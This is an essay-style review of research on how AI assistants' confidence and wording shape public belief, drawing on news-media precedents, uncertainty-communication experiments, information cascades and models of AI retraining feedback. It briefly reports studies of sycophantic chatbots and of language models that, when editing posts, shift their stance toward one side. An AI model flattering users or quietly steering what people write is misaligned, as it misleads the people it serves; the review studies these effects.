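Experiments with planted errors show what happens when an assistant is wrong, but they can't show whether relying on one does harm overall. Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, suggests a suitable test: whether handing over the work of collecting and processing information damages a person's ability to acquire true beliefs. By that test, deferring to a source more accurate than oneself is an improvement, even if it means thinking less independently.

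The best evidence on political questions supports this view. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the United Kingdom researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a search engine, and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics before and after their research.

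Researching the statements increased belief in the true ones and reduced belief in the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount whether people used a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. In a further study with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference. This contrasts with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, perhaps because their AI was explicitly allowed to say false things and discussed one narrow question at a time.

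This is good evidence that ordinary use of chatbots does not make people worse informed than the usual alternative. The study used older models without web search, and current assistants are more accurate, so the comparison might now favor chatbots. But it covered short sessions on four issues and tested statements known to be true or false, so it did not show whether people became too sure about questions the evidence leaves open.

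On those questions, adopting an assistant's answer can be reasonable when adopting its certainty is not. The Brier score, which can reward a model for stating its actual chance of being right, works for readers too. Someone who is undecided on a yes-or-no question, at 50%, has a penalty of 0.25 whichever answer is true. Someone who fully adopts a confidence of q, above 0.5, from answers that are right with probability p has a lower expected penalty only if

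p > (q + 0.5)/2.

If a plain statement conveys 95% confidence, a reader who adopts that confidence does better than if she stayed undecided only when such answers are right more than 72.5% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, her penalty rises from 0.25 to about 0.36. It would have fallen slightly, to 0.24, if she had adopted the same answers with 60% confidence. If she cautiously moves only a third of the way from 50% toward 95%, she ends up at 65%, and the threshold drops to 57.5%.

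An individual reader can therefore safely depend on an assistant when it is more accurate than she is on the kind of question she asked and its wording separates well-supported answers from doubtful ones. A good record on other kinds of question is not enough. Given Hardwig's exceptions, the assistant should also disclose disagreement among experts and should not slant its answers to please the user or serve the company that runs it. For the public as a whole, it also matters whether everyone depends on the same source.

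Not every reader has to check an assistant's answers, as long as somebody does and the corrections reach the developer. Auditors can check private answers by asking the assistants the same questions.

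## What news media show about one wording reaching a whole public

Long before AI assistants existed, a few organizations could put the same wording in front of millions of people. Many newspapers print the same news agency article, and journalists at rival papers follow similar unwritten rules about when to quote a second opinion. Some news habits have made uncertain matters look settled, and others have made settled matters look disputed. Researchers have measured how some of these habits affect readers, so news is the best-documented precedent for the claim that the confidence assistants express could shift what the public believes.

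### A news agency drops a term

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency whose articles many American newspapers and broadcasters run with little or no change. Its guidelines used to recommend the term "illegal immigrant" for people living in the United States without legal authorization, but in April 2013 it abruptly banned the term. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, Djourelova (2023) used the ban as a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects some people more than others.

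Newspapers relied on the AP to different degrees. Djourelova measured each newspaper's reliance before the ban by counting the articles about immigrants that it had credited to or copied from the AP. If the AP's wording influences opinion, views on immigration should have changed more after the ban in counties whose newspapers relied heavily on the AP. Djourelova tested this with surveys of about 192,000 people in 2,143 counties between 2010 and 2017.

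The term almost disappeared from AP articles, and the change spread to outlets that relied on the AP. An earlier version of the paper, *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2020), reports that articles using the term fell by 28% in those outlets, relative to others. Readers often had no way to know where the wording came from, because newspapers credited the AP no more than 60% of the time even when an article's opening was nearly identical to an AP dispatch.

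According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), support for increasing border security fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) in reliance on the AP. That is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Support also fell for letting police question suspected unauthorized immigrants and for fining firms that employ them. Views on granting legal status showed no clear change in any year.

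Several checks suggest that the ban caused the shift. Before 2013, opinion in the two kinds of county had moved in parallel. Reliance on Reuters, an agency that did not change its wording until 2014, predicted no similar shift. Djourelova also found that the ban had no detectable effect on views about abortion, gay marriage or health care, or on how people voted. The effect on views about border security was still present in 2017, while the new wording remained in use. It was larger among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants, much as an AI's tone had more effect on people who began with a weak belief.

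The effect looks small partly because the counties' newspapers differed little in how often they used the term. Djourelova's estimates imply that support for border security falls by about 4.5 points when the term's share of articles about immigrants falls by 10 points. A standard deviation of reliance on the AP therefore corresponds to a difference of less than 2 points in that share. This rough calculation assumes that the ban affected readers only through that term.

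The case also involves more than wording, because AP writers mostly avoided the banned term by leaving out legal status altogether. Djourelova's review of survey experiments suggests that this omission matters. Of four studies that compared "undocumented" with "illegal" immigrants, two found no effect and two found that "undocumented" lowered hostile or restrictive views by 8% to 9%. In one of the two studies that found an effect, "immigrants" alone lowered those views by 29%.

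Some of the shift may have been a reaction to the questionnaire itself. Several answer options used the words "illegal immigrants", and although the border security option did not, it appeared in the same list. Respondents whose newspapers had dropped the term may have found it more jarring than other respondents did.

More fundamentally, the method detects only differences between counties. Across the counties in the survey, the average share of articles about immigrants that used the term fell from 30% before the ban to 14% after it, and much of that fall occurred regardless of how much a newspaper relied on the AP. If the nationwide change in vocabulary also moved opinion, comparing counties would miss it. A study of an assistant that nearly everyone used would have the same problem.

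Outside researchers could still borrow the design by surveying people who rely on an assistant to different degrees, before and after an update that changes how much it hedges. The effect of hedging would be harder to isolate, though, because an update often changes accuracy, length and tone at the same time. When the AP changed one term, the volume, slant and sentiment of its immigration coverage stayed about the same.

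### False balance as over-hedging

Journalists can also make readers too doubtful. False balance means giving opposing views similar prominence when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one of them. This is a form of over-hedging, even if every sentence in the article is accurate, because readers may conclude that experts are divided. The standard example is coverage of climate change, and Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) gives coverage of COVID-19 as another.

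Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined a random sample of 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans contribute to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, the approach closest to the scientific position at the time. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% emphasized doubt about it.

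Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the pattern more to professional norms than to political bias. A reporter on deadline who can't judge a scientific claim can quote someone on each side instead, but this practice also gave a platform to people who deliberately manufactured doubt. An assistant that presents several views whenever a topic is controversial takes a similar shortcut.

Their study measured newspaper coverage, so it can't show that balance changed what the public believed. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) makes this objection and cites surveys in which the American public strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. Those surveys are a good reason to doubt that false balance kept people from learning the main conclusion. But people can accept that the climate is changing and still underestimate how far scientists agree about it, and false balance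 should most directly affect their estimate of that agreement.

The habit has since weakened. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the science accurately, 6% gave false balance, and 4% denied or minimized the human contribution. Several conservative newspapers were less accurate than the rest. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the later one covered more countries and included letters and editorials, but the difference in results is so large that these factors probably don't explain all of it.

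Columbia Journalism Review quotes the researcher Rachel Wetts, who concluded in 2020 that journalists "continue to provide 'false balance'" on climate change. She had found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage as those supporting it. Her finding can be true even if false balance about the science has gone, because an article can state the science correctly and still give opponents of climate policy more attention.

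McAllister and colleagues also note that other writers had cited the 2004 study more than 800 times since 2016, often as evidence of a continuing problem. Findings about assistants' tone can become outdated even faster.

### When readers know the tally

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) used experiments to test whether false balance still misleads people who know exactly how many experts are on each side.

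In three of the experiments, participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed and negative reviews, then estimated its overall score. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labeled as such. The excerpts made people slightly worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided them. In the first experiment, the average estimate for well-reviewed films was 88 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90 without. The excerpts had a much larger effect on perceived agreement. In the third experiment, people who had read opposing excerpts rated the critics' general agreement about one standard deviation lower.

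The last experiment used real votes by a panel of economists. Each of 393 participants saw the tally for one of four statements. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from each side. On statements with a strong consensus, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. The comments made little difference on statements that split the panel. Whether the tally came before or after the comments did not affect perceived agreement.

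Koehler suggests that readers may forget that someone picked the dissenting comment because it dissented. They may also sort opinion into two camps and start to think the split is even, or the clash itself may make them unsure. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also covered films and economics, where most participants had no strong views, and mainly measured beliefs about the experts rather than participants' own opinions.

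If an assistant says "most experts agree" but then gives the minority view a paragraph as long and vivid as the majority's, readers could think experts agree less than the opening sentence conveyed.

A clear statement of where the evidence lies still helps. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and David Rapp found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read a consensus view. The contrarian's credentials made no difference, Northwestern University reports. But participants who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence did not lower their estimates, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus.

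The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem. Everyone in Koehler's experiments, including the comparison group, saw the tally, so the results show only the distortion that remained despite it. Without the tally, the comments might have misled people far more. An assistant could therefore reduce false balance a good deal by stating the weight of evidence, and further by giving minority views less space.

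### How stated doubt affects trust

Journalists and scientists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*). In the first experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text giving a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming.

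Some participants saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Still others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated how uncertain the figure seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who wrote the report. Higher ratings mean more uncertainty or more trust.

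| Average rating | Figure alone | With a numeric range | With doubt in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no reliable effect on trust in the figure or the writers. Doubt expressed in words lowered trust in the figure by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. It also slightly lowered trust in the writers, but that effect did not recur in the second experiment. A later study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), found that a numeric range may slightly lower trust in the number, with no effect on trust in its source.

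A warning about uncertainty should lower people's trust in a figure, but only as much as the likely error justifies. The unemployment range extends less than 5% above and below the estimate, so readers who see it learn that the error is probably small. The verbal version doesn't give the size of the error, and readers seem to have assumed it was larger.

But people may not register how much doubt a range expresses. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the range, and changed the verbal version to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. None of these changes clearly affected how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers responded more to whether doubt was expressed, and in what form, than to how much there was. An assistant that chooses between "slightly" and "very" uncertain may therefore convey less of the difference than its developers expect.

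These experiments concerned figures with a measurable margin of error, which many contested questions don't have. An assistant can give a range for an unemployment rate, but it can't easily give one for whether social media harms teenagers, where researchers disagree about what their data mean.

### Whether confident claims travel further

A well-hedged statement has little effect on the public if nobody passes it on. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 2.16 million posts on Twitter, now X, that reported scientific findings between 2017 and 2023. A language model scored how uncertain each post sounded.

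Among posts by the same user, those that were one standard deviation more uncertain received about 4% fewer shares. Across users, those whose posts were on average one standard deviation more uncertain received about 10% fewer. The comparison within users is more informative because it removes stable differences between people, such as their reputation. It still doesn't prove that hedging caused the difference, since people may hedge most about less striking findings.

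To test cause and effect, Stavrova and colleagues had ChatGPT write a confident and a doubtful version of ten posts, then showed each of 292 people five confident and five doubtful ones. Participants were about a fifth of a standard deviation less willing to share the doubtful versions and trusted them about two-fifths of a standard deviation less. The confident versions used phrases such as "unequivocally demonstrates" and the doubtful ones phrases such as "might potentially", so the experiment compared emphatic claims with heavily hedged ones and can't show how people would have responded to plain statements.

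The effect on what people see is probably modest. If half of all posts were one standard deviation more uncertain than the other half, and each got 4% fewer shares, the more uncertain half would get 49% of all shares instead of 50%. If users share assistants' answers in a similar way, the answers that reach people who never asked would be slightly more confident, on average, than those the assistants gave. That would make any under-hedging by the assistants slightly worse and offset a little of any over-hedging.

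### Forecasts that made elections look settled

A correct probability can still mislead readers. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are normally distributed, the candidate has an 84% chance of getting more than half the vote. The race sounds nearly settled when reported as "an 84% chance of winning," though the same forecast sounds close when reported as "52% of the vote."

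American news outlets increasingly reported candidates' chances of winning in the years before the 2016 presidential election. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested how people respond to these forecasts and to forecasts of vote share. Participants who saw a chance of winning were more certain about who would win than those who saw the expected vote share. Many also confused the two, and reading an 84% chance of winning as 84% of the vote would suggest a landslide. In a game where voting cost money, participants voted less when the stated odds were more lopsided.

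Randomized comparisons support the finding about certainty, but it is much less clear that forecasts kept people from voting in 2016. The game was only a simplified election, and the survey respondents who expected a decisive result and reported voting less may have differed from other people in other ways.

This case suggests that stating more percentages may not be enough. The 84% could be perfectly calibrated and still make people too sure of a comfortable victory. Readers also have few chances to learn what such a number means, because a presidential election happens only every four years, whereas they can check a weather forecast the next day. An assistant that gives a percentage should therefore say what the percentage refers to, and it may help to restate it in another form, such as "she would lose about one time in six".

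### When one frame meets another

Most framing experiments show people only one version of an issue, which exaggerates the effect framing has when people hear several. In 2004, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault published experiments in which some people heard competing arguments. One was about whether to allow a rally by a group with extreme views. People who heard only an argument about free speech became more supportive, and people who heard only about the risk of violence became less so. Those who heard both tended to choose the side that fit their existing values.

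Dennis Chong and James Druckman extended this work in 2007 by varying how strong the arguments were and how often people saw them. Strength mattered more than repetition. Competing arguments changed the influence of framing but didn't remove it. Two strong opposing arguments tended to leave people in between, while a weak argument set against a strong one could push people away from the side it was meant to support.

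Someone who used to read two newspapers and now asks one assistant may no longer see competing frames. The assistant could present both frames itself, which suits a question of values such as assisted dying but would be false balance on the causes of global warming.

A single assistant presenting both sides also differs from two rival newspapers, each of which has a reason to find the best case for its own position. If the assistant states one side's argument weakly, Chong and Druckman's findings suggest that side could end up worse off than if the assistant had left the argument out.

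Evidence from outside the laboratory doesn't settle how much a second source protects people. Djourelova estimated the effect of the AP's ban separately in counties with one major newspaper and counties with two or more. The effect was somewhat smaller in the second group, but the estimate was too imprecise to show a real difference. Two newspapers that both print AP articles also give readers little variety in wording, as would two assistants with similar habits.

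### How assistants differ from newspapers

Editors at each newspaper could restore the old term in AP stories, and left-leaning outlets cut their use of it more than others did. No editor reviews an AI assistant's answer before the user reads it, so a change in how the assistant writes can reach all its users on the same day.

Tailoring answers to each user would weaken any common effect. The Associated Press sent all its clients the same article, while an assistant may frame an issue differently for two people, although its tone could still be similar.

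Unlike newspaper readers, people using an assistant can ask how strong the evidence is for what they're told. They can also ask for the assistant's reasons, the best opposing argument or a probability, which gives them a way to correct both false certainty and false balance. This helps only people who think to ask, and a confident first answer gives users little reason to do so.

The AP's ban on one term affected views on one issue, but an AI assistant's habit of hedging too much or too little could affect its answers about medicine, history and economics at once. In Koehler's study, opposing reviews made participants see film critics as more divided in general. An assistant that presented every topic as a debate might similarly lead people to see experts as divided on most things, although nobody appears to have tested this.

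Newspapers show immigration stories to people who didn't ask about them, while assistants mostly answer questions that users choose. This limits how many people see an assistant's wording on any one topic, and those who do see it often haven't made up their minds. The user also partly sets the frame. Someone who asks why "illegal immigrants" get benefits has already chosen the term and assumed that these immigrants receive them. The assistant then has to decide whether to repeat the term, replace it or question the assumption, while the AP made one decision about the term for all its readers.

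## How a shared adviser changes the judgment of a crowd

An assistant's wording affects each reader's judgment and also makes readers' errors more alike. That matters for elections, markets, juries and opinion polls, which all combine many people's judgments. A group's combined judgment can get worse when its members share one adviser, even if the advice improves each member's own judgment.

### Why crowds can be right

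If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, the average is often closer to the truth than a typical guess. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) calls a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random. The classic conditions for this, which the paper credits to Francis Galton's 1907 work, are that people's judgments are largely unbiased and independent, so that high and low errors cancel.

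The formula behind the effective number of assistants applies to people too. If each person's error is zero on average and has variance s², and any two people's errors correlate at r, the average error of n people has variance

s² × [(1 − r)/n + r].

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the crowd grows, but r stays the same. If a typical error is 20 points, the average of 100 independent people has a typical error of 2 points, and the average of a million has one of 0.02. If their errors have a correlation r of just 0.1, the figures are 6.6 and 6.3 points, so adding 999,900 people to the first 100 barely reduces the error.

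Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the formula to twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts the random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but cuts the typical bias only to about 95%.

Sharing an assistant creates this kind of correlation. In an invented example, a thousand people make independent errors of typically 20 points, and the assistant they share has a typical error of 10. Everyone moves 40% of the way toward its answer. A typical person's error falls from 20 points to 12.6, because the assistant is more accurate than they are. But everyone now shares 40% of the assistant's error, so the typical error of the crowd's average rises about sixfold, from 0.6 points to 4.

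Real crowds seldom start out so independent. Reia and Fontanari (2020) found in *Wisdom of crowds* that the average beat every individual in less than 2% of the forecasts they examined, and beat most individuals in less than 70%. An assistant can't take away independence that people never had, and it can reduce an error they already share. Suppose the public underestimates scientists' agreement on climate change by 30 points on average and an assistant underestimates it by 5. If people move 40% of the way toward the assistant's estimate, their average error falls to 20 points.

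### Three people and one answer

Models of belief often convert a probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85, and 90% has 2.20. Probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds, so 30% has −0.85.

Take another invented example, in which three people put the chance that a claim is true at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They ask the same assistant and give its answer a weight of 0.4 in log-odds:

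new log-odds = 0.6 × old log-odds + 0.4 × log-odds of the assistant's wording.

If people take the wording to mean a probability of 0.9, the most doubtful person's log-odds become 0.6 × (−0.85) + 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.37, a probability of 0.59. The table compares that wording with a more cautious one.

| | Before asking | Wording reads as 0.9 | Wording reads as 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful person | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
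| Undecided person | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Inclined to believe | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

With either wording, the gap in log-odds between the most and least doubtful people shrinks to 60% of its original size. How much it shrinks depends on the weight people give the answer, while the wording determines where their views settle. If the evidence warrants a probability of 0.7, the surer wording has pushed the average 12 points too high, even though both answers favor the same conclusion.

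The surer wording also changes what an outsider would conclude. In a yes-or-no poll taken before the three people asked the assistant, one would have said yes, one no, and one would have been undecided. Now all three say yes. An analyst who treated their new opinions as independent evidence and added up the log-odds would get 2.64, or a probability of 93%, which is higher than the assistant's own 90%. The people's original opinions cancel exactly, so this result comes entirely from counting the assistant's answer three times.

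*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers some evidence that views narrow. It reports that advice from an AI made people's choices converge even though the AI was sycophantic. But Spiro found no detectable AI influence on Metaculus forecasters across 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their forecasts moved toward AI models' answers, but their general movement toward the truth explained the shift.

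That result is weak evidence against an effect. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. Its later forecasts began in February 2023, before people had had much time to start relying on ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the AI models in the study, so they had less reason than most people to defer to one.

### When agreement stops adding evidence

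People often judge a claim partly by how many others believe it. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this habit when everyone has seen the same AI output. In the model, people decide one after another whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression, which is right with probability q, and sees the same AI label as everyone else, which is right with probability α. Each also sees the earlier people's verdicts, but not the impressions behind them. They add up the evidence in log-odds and choose the more likely verdict.

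Write L(x) for ln(x/(1 − x)), the weight of evidence from a source that is right with probability x. The AI's label is then worth

k* = L(α)/L(q)

private impressions. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, k* is 1.73/0.85, or about 2. Suppose the label says "true" and the first person's impression says "false". The label outweighs the impression, so she says "true". She would have said the same if her impression had agreed with the label, so the next person learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position she was. Everyone follows the AI, and nobody's own impression ever becomes public.

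Economists call this an information cascade. It starts with the first person whenever k* is 1 or more. After ten people have agreed, an observer who treated their verdicts as independent would put the odds that they were right at about 4,800 to 1. The only evidence behind them is the AI's label, which justifies odds of less than 6 to 1.

When k* is below 1, the first people still act on their own impressions, which can overturn either a wrong label or a correct one. With q at 70%, the crowd settles on the truth 89% of the time when the label is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. A crowd that follows the AI from the start can't correct its mistakes, so the figures become 100% and 0%. Following the AI from the start is therefore better overall if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

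Lu and colleagues compared the model with an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 people judged news stories one after another, in 480 sequences. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time. These figures make k* about 18, so people who knew them would always have followed the AI. Participants did not always follow it, and when they saw its label after recording an impression, they gave the label 0.49 times the weight of that impression on average. About 20% of participants belonged to a subgroup that gave the label at least as much weight as their own impression and so would start a cascade.

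The label still had a large effect on what groups concluded. When it was wrong, groups that saw it settled on the truth well under half the time, compared with about 54% for groups that did not see it. People gave the label as much weight as about 3.5 earlier verdicts if they saw it after forming an impression, and about 6 if they saw it before. People who ask an assistant about an unfamiliar question are closer to seeing the label first, since they usually have no view yet.

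The threshold depends on how accurate people think the AI is, which may differ from how accurate it really is. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, overrating the AI does more harm than underrating it. If people are right 70% of the time and treat an AI that is right 55% of the time as better than themselves, the crowd's accuracy falls from about 77% to 55%, below what it would reach with no AI. If people underrate a strong AI, they only miss some of the information it could have given them.

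Lu and colleagues did not model displayed confidence, so applying these results to an assistant's tone is an inference. But in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, confident phrases made readers think an answer was more likely to be right, so tone could plausibly raise perceived accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time on some type of disputed question. If its wording leads people to believe it is right 60% of the time, k* is about 0.5, and the model implies that the crowd settles on the truth 78% of the time. If the same answers are worded so that people believe it is right 85% of the time, k* is about 2, everyone follows the assistant, and the crowd is right 60% of the time.

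These figures apply only when the question has a true answer, people's impressions are independent, and they can see a record of earlier verdicts. People who consult an assistant privately have no such record. But they do hear what friends and colleagues think, usually without learning who asked an assistant first, so the same overcounting can happen.

### When the assistant learns from the public

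People write about what they have learned, and developers train later models on what people write. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to a standard model in which people repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to. Person i's belief at time t is pᵢ(t), and the AI's output is a(t). They change as follows:

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼpⱼ(t) + βᵢ × a(t)

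a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ(t)

Here Tᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j, βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI, and αᵢ is person i's share of the AI's training data (a different α from the accuracy in the cascade model). The AI updates quickly when ρ is low. For example, if someone's friends average 50%, the AI's estimate is 80% and β is 0.2, that person's estimate moves to 56%. If the public average in the training data is also 50%, the AI's estimate moves to 77% when ρ is 0.9 and to 53% when ρ is 0.1.

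In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, everyone eventually reaches the same belief. They compare this consensus with the simple average of the information people started with, which is the best possible estimate. The consensus can differ from that average even without an AI, because people listen mostly to their own group. A majority twice the size of the minority should supply two-thirds of the consensus, but in the model its share approaches four-fifths as the two groups become more segregated.

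An AI that updates quickly learns these lopsided beliefs and repeats them to everyone, and people's next beliefs become its next training data. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether a developer could choose training weights that improve the consensus under every pattern of reliance on the AI and across a range of levels of segregation. They prove that essentially no choice of weights does this when ρ is below a threshold, where updating is fast, but that a range of weights does when ρ is above it.

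The theorem allows that a fast-updating AI can still improve the consensus in a particular society, and a developer who knew exactly who listens to whom might find suitable weights. But the theorem requires the same weights to work in every society, which is reasonable because no developer has that knowledge. It also assumes that nobody receives new evidence after the start. In reality, new trials of magnesium or new climate data can pull both the public and the assistant back toward the truth.

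Giving the smaller group more training weight is not a reliable fix either. In the model, when people rely only lightly on the AI, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately segregated, overcorrects if they mix freely, and makes matters worse if they hardly talk to each other.

An assistant that searches the web can draw on last week's articles, including some that people wrote with an assistant's help. Search may therefore feed assistants' output back into their answers faster than retraining does. The model includes neither this faster feedback nor stated confidence. Confidence would most naturally enter through β, if people rely more on an assistant that sounds sure.

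Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several specialized ones. They imagine two topics and two groups, each with firsthand information about only one topic. Two specialized AIs, each learning about one topic only from the group informed about it, improve the consensus on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI makes the consensus worse on at least one topic. The global AI uses the same training weights for every topic, so weights that favor cardiologists on heart disease will also favor them over economists on tariffs.

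Much of this follows from the model's definitions. The specialized AIs learn only from people who know the subject, and those people also rely on them most. A "global" AI weights its sources the same way for every topic, which a single company's assistant need not do. An assistant that relies on medical journals for questions about magnesium and on economists for questions about tariffs would behave more like the specialized AIs. The result is therefore more about which sources inform each answer than about how many assistants there are.

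### Counting the same evidence twice

That model includes what people believe but not how sure they are. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) include both in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which makes their model more relevant to the worry about public certainty. In it, many users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps gathering evidence, tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are, and then updates on its answer. Users mistakenly treat that answer as independent evidence, even though it already incorporates their own beliefs. They become surer, and the AI learns from their greater certainty and passes it back to them.

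Whether this loop dies out or takes over depends on a product:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI.

The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by their trust in the adviser and by the adviser's trust in them. Trust of 1 means treating someone else's belief as being as reliable as one's own, and trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of its claimed weight. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's belief eventually converges on the truth. If it is above 1, everyone becomes confident of a false value, even though fresh evidence keeps arriving. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1.

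Even with a billion users, this formula does not make lock-in certain. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI gave each of 100 users a trust of 1/100, the product would equal the users' trust in the AI, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. The AI in the model also has no outside knowledge except its own measurements, whereas developers can train real assistants on material that users did not influence and check them against it.

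Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from Reddit debates, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On each topic, opinions gathered near one extreme. The simulated people were copies of one model and received no new evidence, so the result illustrates the mechanism but can't show that humans would behave the same way.

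The evidence from real use comes from about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 and rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward when new versions of the models appeared, but after accounting for differences between users, only two of the six measures showed a statistically reliable fall. The data show what people wrote about, which may change when they find new uses for a chatbot, but not how certain they were.

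A retraining loop could also leave the public with less evidence. Someone who works through a hard problem often produces knowledge that others can use, as when a doctor publishes an unusual case. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which accurate AI advice gives people less reason to make that effort, so public knowledge declines and the AI's advice eventually gets worse too. This collapse occurs only if people cut back their effort sharply, which professional duty, curiosity or institutional rules can prevent.

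Baumann and Akçay (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. In their model, each person gains by using AI, but widespread use fills the training data with AI output, and later models lose the rare parts of human writing. Those losses would likely include minority views and unusual caveats. The size of the harm depends on how strongly AI text feeds back into training. Assistants have become more accurate since 2023 despite the spread of such text, so any damage has not yet outweighed other improvements.

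People can also break the loop themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves or copy an AI that tracks the population's average belief. Easy copying brings no lasting benefit on its own, because fewer people then gather the information that others copy. The population does benefit when people learn for themselves after a copied answer fails, but they have to notice the failure, and users of everyday assistants often can't.

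### When AI edits what people tell one another

An assistant can influence people who never ask it anything by rewriting what others say to them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented post stating that AI "might be a useful tool" in education. The edited version drops the hedge and urges readers to "embrace" AI's potential to "revolutionize education".

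To test for such changes, the researchers told nine language models to improve or draft social media posts on contested topics while keeping the original voice and meaning. Software then scored how strongly each text favored one side. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts toward "in favor" on feminism, abortion and climate change, and toward "against" on atheism. Models from different developers mostly shifted posts in the same direction. The scores measure which side a text favors and how clearly, so they can't be used to tell whether a model removed a hedge or changed the argument.

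The researchers then modeled a network in which each person's opinion is a mixture of the one they started with and their neighbors' posts, as edited by the AI. The weight on the starting opinion is λ, or stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI moves each post a fraction 1 − m of the way toward a fixed position. The shift in average opinion is then larger than the AI's effect on a single round of posts by a factor of

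(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose average opinion is 50%, the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 70%, and people's stubbornness, λ, is 0.2. One round of editing shifts the average post by 2 points. Over time, average opinion shifts by 2 × 0.8/0.28, or about 5.7 points. The shift grows because edited posts change readers' opinions, and the AI then edits those readers' next posts too. If λ were 0.6, the final shift in opinion would be smaller than 2 points.

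In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect, the largest ratio among the populations tested. The shift can still be small if the initial bias is small. The model also assumes that readers take edited posts at face value, but people who learn that every post on a site sounds enthusiastic may start to discount enthusiasm.

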